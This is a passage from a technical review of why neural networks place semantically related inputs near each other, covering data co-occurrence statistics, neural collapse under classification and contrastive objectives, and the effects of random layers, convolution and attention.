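The evidence from ordinary text is less clear. In tables of 1,000 words and 10,000 short contexts, single patterns usually had no clear meaning, but combinations of five to seven picked out groups such as past-tense verbs, months and numbers. Grouping GPT-2's word vectors in the same way also gave interpretable clusters. However, the theory does not cover models with far fewer dimensions than words, which includes practical language models. The proof about learning order also does not extend to the cross-entropy objective these models use.

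### Months in a circle

Shared contexts can also determine the shape of a whole group of neighbours. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) start by observing that how strongly two months co-occur depends almost entirely on the interval between them. March and April, for example, co-occur about as strongly as September and October. In a table of co-occurrences with this symmetry, each row is the previous row shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of such a table are waves, because shifting a wave only changes its phase.

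The theory therefore predicts the coordinates of month $m$. With $\theta=2\pi m/12$, its vector is proportional to

$$(a_1\cos\theta,\; a_1\sin\theta,\; a_2\cos2\theta,\; a_2\sin2\theta,\;\dots),$$

where the amplitudes $a_1,a_2,\dots$ shrink as the waves get faster. The first two coordinates dominate and trace a circle, so March lies between February and April. Years do not wrap around, and the same reasoning gives them an open curve. For places, a model in which co-occurrence depends only on distance predicts a distorted map. Karkada and colleagues found good agreement with these predictions in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the internal representations of large language models. They compared overall shapes and dot products between all pairs, and did not count neighbours.

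In their most informative experiment, they deleted every month–month entry from a co-occurrence table for 25,000 words and computed embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. The months, excluding the ambiguous word "May", still formed a circle in the right order, and the dot products of their embeddings closely matched the original month–month co-occurrences. This happened because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the reverse, so entries throughout the table reflect the time of year. A few strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

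This result answers the objection that "March" and "April" are neighbours only because writers mention them together. It also explains why deleting some of the data may leave neighbours unchanged. The seasonal pattern gets stronger with the number of seasonal words, but the deletion affects only 144 entries.

The same circle appears in other models. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) reports it in an autoencoder trained on lists of the words in each passage. If text statistics determine such shapes, separately trained networks should form the same ones, as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis suggests. But the deletion experiment involved only word embeddings, and language models also adjust to context in ways the theory leaves out. For example, when a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the arrangement of the months becomes more circular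 from layer to layer.

### Contexts that never repeat

The account based on shared next words is hard to apply to long texts. "San Francisco is famous for its" may occur many times in a training set, followed by "skyscrapers", "beaches" or "restaurants", but a context of a thousand words almost never occurs twice. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) point out in *Structure Before Collapse* that most contexts in long-text training therefore have a single observed next word.

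When every context has only one next word, the formula for $\tilde s_i\cdot\tilde s_j$ gives two contexts a score of $1-1/V$ if that word is the same and $-1/V$ if it is different. A context followed by "beaches" is then no closer to one followed by "restaurants" than to one followed by "sun". The same applies to AlexNet's photographs, since each has exactly one class label.

Every text starts with short contexts, which do repeat, and what a model learns from them might carry over to longer ones. Zhao and colleagues leave open how much short contexts contribute. They also found that small transformers trained with one label per context still grouped contexts by meaning for a while, so shared labels cannot be the only source of such groups.

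The missing source could be the content of the contexts. Zhao and Thrampoulidis's theory lets each context have any vector, regardless of the words it shares with other contexts. A real network computes the vector from the words, so two long passages about San Francisco that differ in one sentence will usually start out with similar representations. The overlap comes from the data, but its effect on distances depends on how the network processes its input.

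### Relations that no pair of words supplies

Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues tested whether models learn relations beyond local co-occurrence (*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, 2025). They trained models to memorise graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by edges. In the edge-only version of the task, the model sees one node and must output a node joined to it. In the main graph, many separate paths run outwards from a central node.

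In the path centre–A–B–C–D, A and D never appear together in training. They also share no neighbour, since A is joined to the centre and B, and D only to C. The argument that linked "hungry" to "thirsty" through shared nouns therefore gives no reason to place A near D.

Even when trained only on single edges, both a transformer and Mamba, an architecture that does not use attention, placed the embedding of the last node on a path closer to the first node of its own path than to the first nodes of other paths. This arrangement also helped the models find the first step towards a path's end node. After additional training on this task with 75% of the paths, they could often find the first step for the remaining paths, with up to 100% accuracy. The graphs had as many as 50,000 nodes.

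So the models did learn relations that no single co-occurrence supplies, but the edges together contain those relations. If $A$ now stands for the table with a 1 for each edge and a 0 elsewhere, each entry of $A^{\ell}$ counts the $\ell$-step routes between two nodes. The strongest patterns in $A$ dominate $A^{\ell}$ when $\ell$ is large, so a model that stores mainly those patterns places nodes near each other if many long routes connect them. In a ring-shaped graph, the strongest patterns are slow waves, as they are for the months.

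A model can fit the same edges without giving nodes meaningful neighbours, which is the harder problem for the data explanation. It can leave the node embeddings in random positions and store the edges in a later layer, like entries in a lookup table. Noroozizadeh and colleagues showed that this works on small graphs by freezing the embeddings and training a single intermediate layer. The models fitted the data, so fitting it did not require related nodes to be close together.

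The usual explanations also did not account for why the models learned the geometry rather than a lookup table. The geometry appeared without weight decay or dropout (a method that randomly switches off neurons during training), and in models wide enough not to need compression. It was not easier to find, since on one small graph gradient descent took two steps to reach the lookup table and about a hundred to reach the geometry. On sparse graphs, the geometry was not much more compact, because the lookup table was at most twice as complex by the paper's measures.

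To study where the geometry comes from, Noroozizadeh and colleagues used a simple model with one vector per node, which cannot store an ordinary lookup table. Even with 100 dimensions, more than the number of nodes in the graph, the model kept mainly the strongest patterns. Earlier theories attributed such a bias to too few dimensions, explicit regularisation or an objective that spans several steps, but none of these applied to this model. Noroozizadeh and colleagues partly explain how its training dynamics produce the bias, but they leave open why deeper models learn a geometry rather than a lookup table. Their experiments used artificial graphs and small to mid-sized models, and they say that extending the result to natural language is far from straightforward.

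Two models that learn the same edges can give a node different nearest neighbours, even when both store the graph geometrically. In models with separate input and output vectors, and in some deeper models, joined nodes can end up far apart while nodes two steps apart end up close. Such nodes share a neighbour in the graph, as "hungry" and "thirsty" share nouns. A shallow model that uses the same vectors for input and output cannot produce this pattern and places joined nodes close together.

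## The view that the training objective sets them

Noroozizadeh and colleagues showed with lookup tables that a model can fit its data without placing related inputs close together. On the view that the training objective sets the positions, inputs become neighbours because moving them together lowers the training loss. This is explicit in contrastive learning, where the objective is defined in terms of closeness. In classification the link has to be argued for, because the objective is defined only in terms of class scores.

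### Why a class gathers at one point

The last layer of a classifier holds a vector $w_c$ for each class $c$ and gives that class the score $w_c\cdot h$, where $h$ is the representation of the input. (Most classifiers also add a constant to each score, which we can leave out here.) For an input with label $y$, the usual objective is the cross-entropy loss:

$$\ell_y(h)=-\log\frac{e^{w_y\cdot h}}{\sum_c e^{w_c\cdot h}}.$$

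The image enters this formula only through $h$. Every elephant photograph therefore has the same loss function, so a given position produces the same loss for all of them.

Many positions give a low loss, however, so the elephants could still end up scattered. Weight decay removes this freedom. Large activations generally require large weights, so we can treat weight decay as a rough penalty on the squared length of $h$. Now take two elephants at $h_1$ and $h_2$ and move both to the midpoint. Cross-entropy is convex in $h$, which means that its value at the midpoint is never above the average of its values at the two ends. The average loss therefore does not rise, while the average squared length falls by

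$$\frac{\|h_1\|^2+\|h_2\|^2}{2}-\left\|\frac{h_1+h_2}{2}\right\|^2=\frac{\|h_1-h_2\|^2}{4}.$$

Any distance between the two elephants adds to the total, so the total is lowest when all elephants are at a single point. Suppose the classifier ignores the second coordinate, and the elephants are at $(3,1)$ and $(3,-1)$. Moving both to $(3,0)$ leaves their scores unchanged and lowers the average squared length from 10 to 9.

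This argument assumes that training can move each representation freely, whatever the image looks like. Researchers call that assumption the unconstrained features model, and most of the theory in this area depends on it.

### The geometry of neural collapse

Real classifiers do approach this state. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three types of convolutional network on seven image datasets with equal numbers of examples per class. Training ran for 300 or 350 epochs (passes through the data), long after the networks classified almost every training image correctly. The last hidden layer converged towards a pattern with four properties:

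1. The representations of each class shrink onto their mean.
2. The class means, after subtracting the average of all of them, have equal lengths and equal angles between every pair.
3. The classifier's vectors $w_c$ point in the same directions as these centred class means.
4. The classifier picks whichever class has the nearest mean.

The angle in the second property follows from the centring. Let $m_1,\dots,m_K$ be the centred means of $K$ classes, each of length $r$, and let $q$ be the dot product of any two. Centred vectors sum to zero, so

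$$0=\Bigl\|\sum_{c=1}^{K} m_c\Bigr\|^2=Kr^2+K(K-1)\,q,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \cos(m_a,m_b)=\frac{q}{r^2}=-\frac{1}{K-1}.$$

With two classes, the class means point in opposite directions, and with three they form the corners of an equilateral triangle. With ten classes, the cosine between any two means is about −0.11, an angle of 96 degrees. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes it is −0.001, almost a right angle. Any two class means are the same distance apart, $r\sqrt{2K/(K-1)}$, so "car" is as far from "truck" as from "dog".

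This arrangement is called a simplex, and it spreads the classes as widely as possible. The squared length of a sum can't be negative, so no set of $K$ vectors of equal length can have an average cosine between pairs below $-1/(K-1)$. Zhao and colleagues prove in the appendix to *Structure Before Collapse* that if the classifier's vectors already form a simplex and all representations have length one, the best position for an elephant gives every wrong class the same score.

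In *The role of class encoding in neural collapse*, Massion, Makhlouf and Massart (2026) found that, with a squared-error objective, a stronger penalty on the constants added to the scores changes the angles between the class means before centring from those of a simplex to right angles. All pairs of classes are equally far apart in both arrangements. Unequal class sizes break this symmetry, but the resulting differences in distance reflect how common the labels are rather than what they mean.

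If the objective alone produces this geometry, the content of the images should not matter. *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (Yang, Steinhardt and Hu, 2023) cites an experiment with random labels by Zhu and colleagues (2021) that supports this prediction.

Under neural collapse, label agreement would be 1, because every neighbour of an elephant would be an elephant. But all the elephants would be at distance zero from one another, so collapse would not determine which ones were retrieved. Even a complete version of this account therefore can't explain why AlexNet retrieved those six photographs. AlexNet was probably also far from collapse, since most neighbours at the output of Doimo's copy of the network came from other classes.

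### A proof for trained networks

The unconstrained features model lets representations take any value, but a real network has to compute them from images. In *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse*, Jacot, Súkeník and colleagues (2024) answer this objection with a theorem about whole networks trained by gradient descent.

The theorem covers networks that end in at least two linear layers, meaning layers that multiply by a weight matrix and do nothing else. Training first brings the network's outputs close to the correct labels, so all elephants have nearly the same output. Their representations just before the last layer can still differ, but only in directions that the last weight matrix $W_L$ ignores. Over a longer second phase, weight decay balances the two final matrices:

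$$W_L^{\top}W_L\approx W_{L-1}W_{L-1}^{\top}.$$

Once they are balanced, layer $L-1$ produces almost no variation in directions that layer $L$ ignores, so the remaining differences between elephants disappear. The second phase takes time roughly proportional to $1/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the weight decay.

Equal spacing of the classes requires more assumptions. Training has to end near the best possible solution, or in one that stays stable at a large learning rate, and the network's final layers must include many linear ones. Balanced linear layers share any uneven stretching equally. If their product stretches some directions 100 times as much as others, each layer does so by a factor of 10 when there are two layers and about 2.2 when there are six. Jacot and colleagues saw the predicted improvement when they added up to six linear layers to a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10.

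The theorem's conditions are far from ordinary practice. The first layer must have at least as many neurons as there are training examples, which would mean 1.2 million for AlexNet's training set. The theorem also requires a squared-error objective, a suitable starting point, small steps computed on the full dataset, and an activation function whose slope never reaches zero, which rules out the common ReLU. It therefore proves that weight decay can cause neural collapse in a real network, but not that it has done so in any familiar one. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues tested more conventional networks in about 3,900 training runs for *Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse* (2026). They found that the networks needed weight decay to approach collapse, and that the choice of optimiser also mattered.

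### Contrastive learning and the choice of pairs

A contrastive objective needs no class labels. It starts with pairs of inputs that the experimenter has decided to treat as similar, called positive pairs. In the version that Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, analysed, the network $f$ gives every input a vector of length one. For a positive pair $x,y$ and $M$ other inputs $x_1,\dots,x_M$ drawn at random, the loss is

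$$-\log\frac{e^{f(x)\cdot f(y)/\tau}}{e^{f(x)\cdot f(y)/\tau}+\sum_{i=1}^{M}e^{f(x_i)\cdot f(y)/\tau}}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. Suppose $\tau=0.5$, the positive pair has a cosine similarity of 0.9, and there is one other input. If that input also has a similarity of 0.9 to $y$, the loss is 0.69. Moving it away until its similarity is zero lowers the loss to 0.15.

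Wang and Isola proved that as $M$ grows, the loss separates into two parts. The first is lowest when both members of every positive pair have the same vector, which they call perfect alignment. The second is lowest when the vectors cover the sphere evenly, which they call perfect uniformity, provided that the network can achieve this. They measure the two properties with

$$\mathcal L_{\text{align}}=\mathbb E\,\|f(x)-f(y)\|^2,\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{uniform}}=\log\,\mathbb E\,e^{-2\|f(u)-f(v)\|^2},$$

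where $x,y$ is a positive pair and $u,v$ are two inputs drawn independently. Lower is better for both.

Networks need both alignment and uniformity to produce useful representations. When Wang and Isola weighted alignment much more heavily than uniformity, the network mapped every image to the same vector. They also continued training a network that had first been trained at a poorly chosen temperature. Its representations became worse for classification when they improved only alignment or only uniformity, and better when they improved both.

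Training directly on alignment and uniformity, without the contrastive loss, worked slightly better than contrastive training for images. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a linear classifier was 74.6% accurate using these representations and 72.8% accurate using contrastive ones. Direct training did worse for sentences, with 73.8% accuracy on the sentiment of film reviews compared with 77.5% for contrastive training. Alignment and uniformity therefore capture most of what the contrastive loss does for images, but apparently less for text. These scores measure how well a linear classifier can separate classes, not how many neighbouring points share a class.

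The objective treats two inputs as similar only if they are paired in training. For images, Wang and Isola paired two randomly altered versions of one photograph, such as two crops. For text, they paired neighbouring sentences from books.

The choice of alterations affects what the network can represent. If they include random shifts of colour, a red car and a bluish version of the same car form a positive pair. A perfectly aligned network gives both the same vector, so colour can't affect which images are the car's neighbours. If the alterations only crop the image, colour can still matter. If we instead paired any two photographs with the same class label, perfect alignment would give every photograph in a class the same vector, which is the first property of neural collapse.

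When each positive pair comes from a single photograph, it is harder to explain why two different elephants should end up close together. No positive pair contains both, and when one appears among the random inputs for the other, the loss pushes them apart just as it would an elephant and a minivan. If all versions of each photograph shared one point, and no two photographs had a version in common, we could swap the positions of an elephant and a minivan without changing the loss, so something else has to bring the elephants together. One possible explanation is that altered versions of different photographs overlap, since a tight crop of grey skin could come from many elephants. Another is that the network computes similar outputs for similar images.

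### Relations that collapse should erase

The classification account has a similar problem with relations between classes. At full collapse, every class is equally far from every other, so distance no longer reflects which classes are more alike. Papyan and colleagues conclude that no pair of classes should then be easier to confuse than any other.

A calculation in *Bound by Semanticity* (Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues, 2026) shows how a network can lose the ability to judge similarity while still identifying items almost perfectly. The paper considers a model that can detect similarity only between items within a certain distance of each other. The items are evenly distributed, and $b$ is the average share of them within that distance of a given item. The model sees two items and then a third. If the third is a repeat of one of them, the model identifies it correctly with probability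 $1-b/2$. If the third is new, the model picks the item closer to it with probability $\tfrac12+b-b^2$. When $b$ is close to zero, identification is almost perfect and similarity judgments are little better than chance. When $b$ is one half, both probabilities are 0.75. Collapsed classes resemble the first case, since the network can identify each class perfectly but can't tell whether a car is more like a truck or a dog.

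Trained classifiers usually do retain such relations. Doimo and colleagues found similar dog breeds close together at the output of ResNet152. The class templates of Filus and colleagues are the vectors $w_c$. In a fully collapsed network with 100 classes, every pair of these vectors would have a cosine of about −0.01. Instead, classes with similar vectors were related in WordNet: their common ancestors had an average depth of about 7 to 8 levels, compared with 8 to 9 for pairs chosen by WordNet's own similarity measures. The networks also tended to confuse classes with similar vectors.

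One possible reply is that these networks had not finished collapsing. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) points out that although collapse describes the best solutions for balanced cross-entropy, standard training does not enforce it. Measurements taken during training support this reply:

- Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025), in *Hypernym Bias*, found that ImageNet classifiers come close to their final accuracy on broad categories within the first epochs and learn specific classes later. Random groups of classes with the same sizes showed no such head start, so the effect does not come from broad categories being easier to guess. Late in training, the relations between classes fade from the representations.
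- Filus and Żarski (2025), in *Inspecting Training Dynamics of Similarity Development in Supervised Vision Networks*, followed six networks for 400 epochs. The vectors of the most similar classes moved together until about epoch 15 in convolutional networks and epoch 40 in transformers, then began to separate before settling. Agreement with WordNet rose rapidly during the first of these phases.

Even an apparently collapsed network can retain relations on a very small scale. Yang and colleagues merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five arbitrary pairs, such as aeroplanes with dogs and cats with ships, and trained a ResNet-18 on the five merged labels. By the standard measures, the representations collapsed into five clusters, but each cluster consisted of two smaller ones that matched the original classes. A clustering method recovered these classes without their labels, and a linear classifier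 trained on the recovered classes identified the original ten in new photographs with over 93% accuracy, about as good as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. The smaller clusters were still visible after 1,000 epochs.

This leftover structure can matter as much as the collapse for nearest neighbours, which depend only on the ranking of distances. A measure of collapse could be near zero while dogs still had other dogs, not aeroplanes, as their neighbours. Yang and colleagues compared average distances and clusters and did not count neighbours, but their result makes this likely.

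They also ran the reverse experiment, splitting each class at random into two labels. The representations first formed ten clusters, one for each real class, and later twenty, one for each label. Photographs whose only systematic difference was an arbitrary label moved apart. This is strong evidence that the objective affects neighbours, though something else must have produced the ten earlier clusters.

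Collapse on the training images may also be a poor guide to how a network represents new ones. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a ResNet18's representations of CIFAR-10 test images did not collapse, and that in several settings performance on test data or new tasks was worse when representations of the training set had collapsed more. Galanti and colleagues concluded in 2021 that collapse extends to test images and new classes, so the question remains disputed.

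### Colours and shapes before collapse

In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao and colleagues tested whether relations between labels can appear when neither the labels nor the objective contains them. They invented a small language with two colours and four shapes, which combine into eight labels. Each of its 800 contexts has three tokens: a unique identification number, a variety of a colour, and a variety of a shape. For example, the context "768, dark red, small circle" has the label "red circle". Each label has 100 contexts, and each context has only one correct label. Under the objective, "red circle" is as different from "red square" as it is from "blue star".

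Zhao and colleagues trained transformers on this task and computed the dot product of the last-layer representations for every pair of contexts. They compared these dot products with two reference matrices. The semantic matrix counts the attributes two contexts share, and the label matrix records only whether they have the same label. The table below gives the values from both reference matrices for one red circle compared with the other 799 contexts.

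| Other context | Number of contexts | Semantic matrix | Label matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | 99 | 2 | 1 |
| Red, different shape | 300 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue circle | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue, different shape | 300 | 0 | 0 |

Around epoch 30, the representations matched the semantic matrix. In some models the correlation was close to 1, so shared colours and shapes explained almost all of the structure. This geometry took only about thirty weight updates to appear, because each epoch was a single update on all 800 contexts. By epoch 10,000 the geometry had weakened, and the representations had moved towards the label matrix, as neural collapse predicts.

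The semantic and label matrices have a correlation of about 0.71 with each other, so even a fully collapsed network would have that correlation with the semantic matrix. Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only pairs with different labels, for which the label matrix is always zero. Among these, pairs that shared a colour or shape were more similar than pairs that shared neither, and this difference also rose early and fell later. The early structure was therefore not just the grouping of identical labels.

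Among models with 1 to 8 layers and 4 to 64 dimensions, the largest showed the strongest semantic structure early in training and came closest to full collapse at the end. This contradicts the idea that small models group contexts by colour and shape because they lack room for eight separate labels. A simplex of eight labels needs seven dimensions, so models with four or six dimensions could not have formed one.

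The fading was stronger in some layers than in others. Semantic structure could persist in early and middle layers while the last layer became organised by label. Related labels may therefore still be neighbours in a middle layer after the last layer has largely lost those relations.

Zhao and colleagues trace the early structure to the inputs with a simpler model. It adds up one learned vector per token and rescales the sum to length one. All red contexts share the vector for "red", so an update that moves a red square towards its label moves every red circle in the same direction. Under simplifying assumptions about the starting point, with the classifier's vectors fixed as a simplex and $m$ contexts per label, the first update moves a red circle's representation approximately in the direction

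$$w_{\text{red circle}}+m\,\bigl(2w_{\text{red circle}}+w_{\text{red square}}+w_{\text{red triangle}}+w_{\text{red star}}+w_{\text{blue circle}}\bigr).$$

The first term comes from the identification number, which no other context shares. The terms in brackets come from the shared colour and shape, and they dominate when there are many contexts per label. Contexts that share an attribute therefore start by moving in similar directions. But at the lowest possible loss, the representations depend only on the labels and form a simplex. Without the rescaling to length one, the simple model keeps its semantic structure even at the end of training.

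In these experiments, the relations between labels come from overlapping inputs and shared weights, and continued training on the objective weakens those relations. This supports the view that the objective makes inputs with the same label cluster, but counts against the view that it places cars near trucks.

### From small languages to language models

The experiments were designed to explain how language models can learn meaning from contexts that almost never repeat, but they do not establish that large language models go through the same two stages.

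One reason is that the small transformers saw the same 800 contexts 10,000 times, whereas language models usually see fresh text throughout training. A language model's training might therefore end long before its representations collapse, but Zhao and colleagues leave open what happens with fresh data. The small transformers also made one prediction per context, instead of one at every position in a text. Language models also typically have far more tokens in their vocabulary than dimensions in their representation space, so a simplex with one corner per token can't fit in that space.

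Two other languages in the same work are somewhat closer to natural languages. In the first, the categories of a subject and a verb together determine which objects can follow, and some verb categories are much more common than others. In the second, nested brackets define a tree, and the category of the next word depends on a particular earlier word in that tree. In both languages, meaning-based structure appeared early and then weakened.

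The weakening was less complete than with colours and shapes. Some relations between labels remained in the first language at epoch 10,000, probably because the categories were uneven, Zhao and colleagues think. In the language with trees, semantic structure peaked later, and groups of related contexts were still faintly visible at the end, especially in models with only 8 or 16 dimensions. Zhao and colleagues suggest that harder-to-learn structure may delay collapse. Natural language is even harder to learn, so its relations might last longer, but three artificial languages are too few to show a trend.

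## The view that the architecture sets them

In Zhao and colleagues' artificial language, red circles and red squares started out close together because the network computed their representations from a shared token. On the architectural view, something similar happens in every network, because layers give similar inputs similar outputs whatever their weights. Inputs therefore have sensible neighbours before training begins, and many of those neighbours stay close afterwards. Researchers can test whether sensible neighbours exist before training by examining networks with random weights, which no data or objective has shaped.

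### What a random layer does to similarity

Consider a fully connected layer, in which every neuron receives the whole input. Each neuron computes $\max(0, w\cdot x)$, known as the ReLU function, with random weights $w$ from a normal distribution. For two inputs $x$ and $y$ at an angle $\theta$, only the part of $w$ in the plane containing both inputs matters, and that part is equally likely to point in any direction. The neuron is active for both inputs if this direction lies within 90 degrees of each, which is true of a share $(\pi-\theta)/2\pi$ of directions. Averaging the product of the two activations gives a value proportional to

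$$\|x\|\,\|y\|\,\bigl(\sin\theta+(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta\bigr).$$

When the inputs point the same way, the bracket equals $\pi$. Dividing by $\pi$ therefore gives the cosine similarity of the two outputs, and with $r=\cos\theta$ for the inputs it is

$$r_{\text{out}}=\frac{\sqrt{1-r^2}+r\,(\pi-\arccos r)}{\pi}.$$

*A Johnson–Lindenstrauss Framework for Randomly Initialized CNNs* (Nachum, Hazła and colleagues, 2021) traces this formula to work from 2009 onwards. The formula is accurate for wide layers, where the randomness of individual neurons averages out. The table shows the results of applying it repeatedly, as in a stack of random layers.

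| Input similarity | After 1 layer | After 2 layers | After 10 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

The slope of the formula is $(\pi-\arccos r)/\pi$. It is never negative, so the order of similarities stays the same, and in an infinitely wide network every input would keep the same neighbours by cosine similarity. The slope is also below 1 except when two inputs point in the same direction, so the differences between similarities shrink. The gap between the top and bottom rows falls from 0.9 to 0.59 after one layer and to 0.08 after ten.

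Real layers have a limited number of neurons, which adds noise to the angles between inputs. According to the formulas in Jakub and Nica's *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (2023), a random layer of 256 neurons multiplies a small angle by a factor that varies by about 9% from one set of weights to another. Two neighbours at almost the same distance from a point can therefore swap order, and the errors build up over many layers. Angles also shrink faster than the infinite-width formula predicts. When Jakub and Nica trained 45 architectures on three image datasets, those with the smallest predicted angles before training tended to have lower test accuracy afterwards, so squeezing all inputs together seems to give training a poor start.

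Shrinking distances could still be useful if it pulled members of the same class together more than it pulled different classes together. *Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights*, a 2015 paper, claimed that random layers do this because they shrink distances most between inputs at small angles. Gulcu and Güngör (2019), in *Comments on "Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights"*, found an error in the proof, and correcting it reverses the conclusion. In the table, $1-r$ falls by 32% for the least similar pair but about 10% for the most similar. Random layers preserve local structure but do not sort inputs into classes.

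### Preserving whatever goes in

An untrained network can leave the similarities between its inputs nearly unchanged. Collell and Moens (2018), in *Do Neural Network Cross-Modal Mappings Really Bridge Modalities?*, took word vectors from GloVe, which is based on co-occurrence counts, and image vectors from a trained ResNet, and passed them through networks with one hidden layer and random weights. They compared the similarities between vectors, before and after, with human ratings of word pairs. On one test of word relatedness, GloVe's rank correlation with the human ratings fell from 0.801 to 0.795. The largest drop in cosine-based scores on any of the six tests was 0.033. None of the tests, which included WordSim353, counts neighbours.

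Collell and Moens trained networks to turn a concept's image vector into its word vector, then compared the ten nearest neighbours of each output on test concepts with those of the input and the target. With ResNet vectors for thousands of ImageNet concepts, the outputs shared 62% of their neighbours with the image vectors and only 27% with the word vectors. The outputs shared more neighbours with the inputs than with the targets in every reported comparison, including those from text to images. This is direct evidence that neighbours can survive training, even when a network is trained to produce different ones. However, the networks were small and fitted their targets imperfectly, and a perfect fit would have given the outputs the same neighbours as the word vectors.

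In both experiments, earlier training or word counts had already given the inputs meaningful neighbours. A network that starts from pixels can preserve only how close images are in pixels. An elephant in a dark forest and an elephant under a bright sky differ in most of their pixels, so a wide random layer keeps them apart. The images that AlexNet placed near each other were generally not close in pixels, so it can't simply have preserved their closeness from the input. The same problem arises for language models, whose token embeddings usually start at random, with "hungry" no closer to "thirsty" than to "rusty".

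### What convolution, pooling and attention add

Some architectures do more than preserve nearness. A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position in an image, so shifting the image shifts the pattern of activations by the same amount. Pooling then combines activations from different positions, for instance by averaging them, which discards some or all of the information about where they occurred.

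Three images, each a ring of six pixels, show the effect. Image A has one bright pixel, at position 1. Image B has one at position 4, and image C has two, at positions 1 and 2. In pixels, A has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with C and zero with B, and C is still closer to A than B is after a wide fully connected layer with random weights. A different network passes random filters two pixels wide over each ring and averages each filter's activations over all positions. It gives A and B exactly the same representation, because they differ only by a shift, and gives C a different one. A's nearest neighbour is now B instead of C, although the network has had no training.

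Pooling is essential because without it, a shifted pattern of activations is still a different vector. Nachum and colleagues passed pairs of natural photographs through one random convolutional layer with 100 filters and found that their cosine similarities hardly changed. For pairs of random noise images, the similarities rose as the formula for fully connected layers predicts. Their explanation is that photographs contain large patches of nearly uniform colour, so most filter positions see no edges. An architecture's effect on distances therefore also depends on the data.

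Several results suggest that untrained convolutional networks bring out some information about class:

- *Learning from Randomly Initialized Neural Network Features* (2022) reports that a linear classifier got 3.4% of ImageNet photographs right from raw pixels and 10.3% from 4,096 features of untrained ResNet-18 networks.
- A random convolutional network with average pooling, in *Image classification and retrieval with random depthwise signed convolutional neural networks* (2018), let a linear classifier place the correct CIFAR-10 class among its top two guesses nearly 90% of the time. The network was also sensitive to the background of the image.
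- In an example from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), 62% of images of cats and cars had a nearest neighbour of the same class in an untrained network, compared with 78% after training. With two equally common classes, chance would give about 50%.

Only the textbook example counts neighbours, and it does so on a two-dimensional map of the representations, which distorts some distances. Together with the untrained network's BAPPS score, these results suggest that, for images, the architecture makes nearby points somewhat more likely to share meaning even before training.

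That head start relies on nearby pixels being related. *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data* (2019) describes swapping each pixel in CIFAR-10 images with a random one within a set distance. As the distance grew, the accuracy of trained convolutional networks fell quickly to its level on fully shuffled images.

Other architectures build in different symmetries. PointNet, which recognises objects from lists of points in space, pools over the points in a way that ignores their order, so reordering a list doesn't change its representation, whatever the weights are. But this doesn't determine the distances between the representations of different objects. Stupariu and Manolache (2026), in *How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks*, found that PointNet's representations had a higher effective rank, meaning that they were spread more evenly across more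 directions, after training with Muon than with Adam.

Attention in a transformer replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of transformed vectors from the whole text. The weights depend on dot products between tokens. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (Giorlandino and Goldt, 2025) reports that small starting parameter values make these weights almost equal in a long text. Every token then gets almost the same average, and the differences between tokens disappear. With large starting values, each token takes nearly all its average from a few arbitrary tokens. A 60-layer transformer failed to train from either starting point.

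Skip connections, which add a layer's input back to its output, prevent the tokens from merging at once. Suppose that two typical tokens have a cosine similarity of 0.5 and that attention averages equally over a long text. Without a skip connection, their similarity becomes 1. If the skip connection adds back the original vectors at full strength, and the random transformation preserves lengths on average, the similarity becomes

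$$\frac{0.5+0.5}{0.5+1}\approx 0.67.$$

The numerator is the overlap of the original vectors plus the squared length of the shared average, and the denominator is the squared length of the original vectors plus that same amount.

Equal averaging also explains why long texts that differ in only one sentence are close together before training. But it gives "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" exactly the same average. Untrained attention therefore places texts close together when they share tokens, and the model still has to learn which differences affect the meaning.

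### The odd-one-out test

If architecture determined which inputs end up close together, trained networks with different architectures should differ in how well they match human judgements of similarity. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* using THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. For this dataset, people had looked at three photographs at a time, such as a cat, a dog and a candelabra, and picked the one least like the others, making 1.46 million choices in total.

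The researchers computed the cosine similarity of each pair of representations and took the photograph outside the most similar pair as the network's odd one out. Accuracy is the share of cases in which this matches the human choice. Guessing gives 33.3%, and disagreement between people limits the best possible score to about 67.2%.

The comparison covered classifiers such as AlexNet, ResNets and vision transformers, networks trained without labels, and models such as CLIP that learned from images paired with text. These examples show how accuracy varied with each training choice:

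| What varied | What stayed the same | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Standard classification on ImageNet | Inception-V1 50.4%, ResNet-50 51.0%, NASNet-L 51.7% |
| Classification objective | ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Label smoothing 45.8%, standard 50.9%, cosine-based 52.8% |
| Objective without labels | ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Jigsaw puzzles 39.6%, SwAV 42.3%, SimCLR 47.3% |
| Dataset | ViT-B/32 transformer | ImageNet with 1,000 classes 37.5%, larger ImageNet 44.7% |

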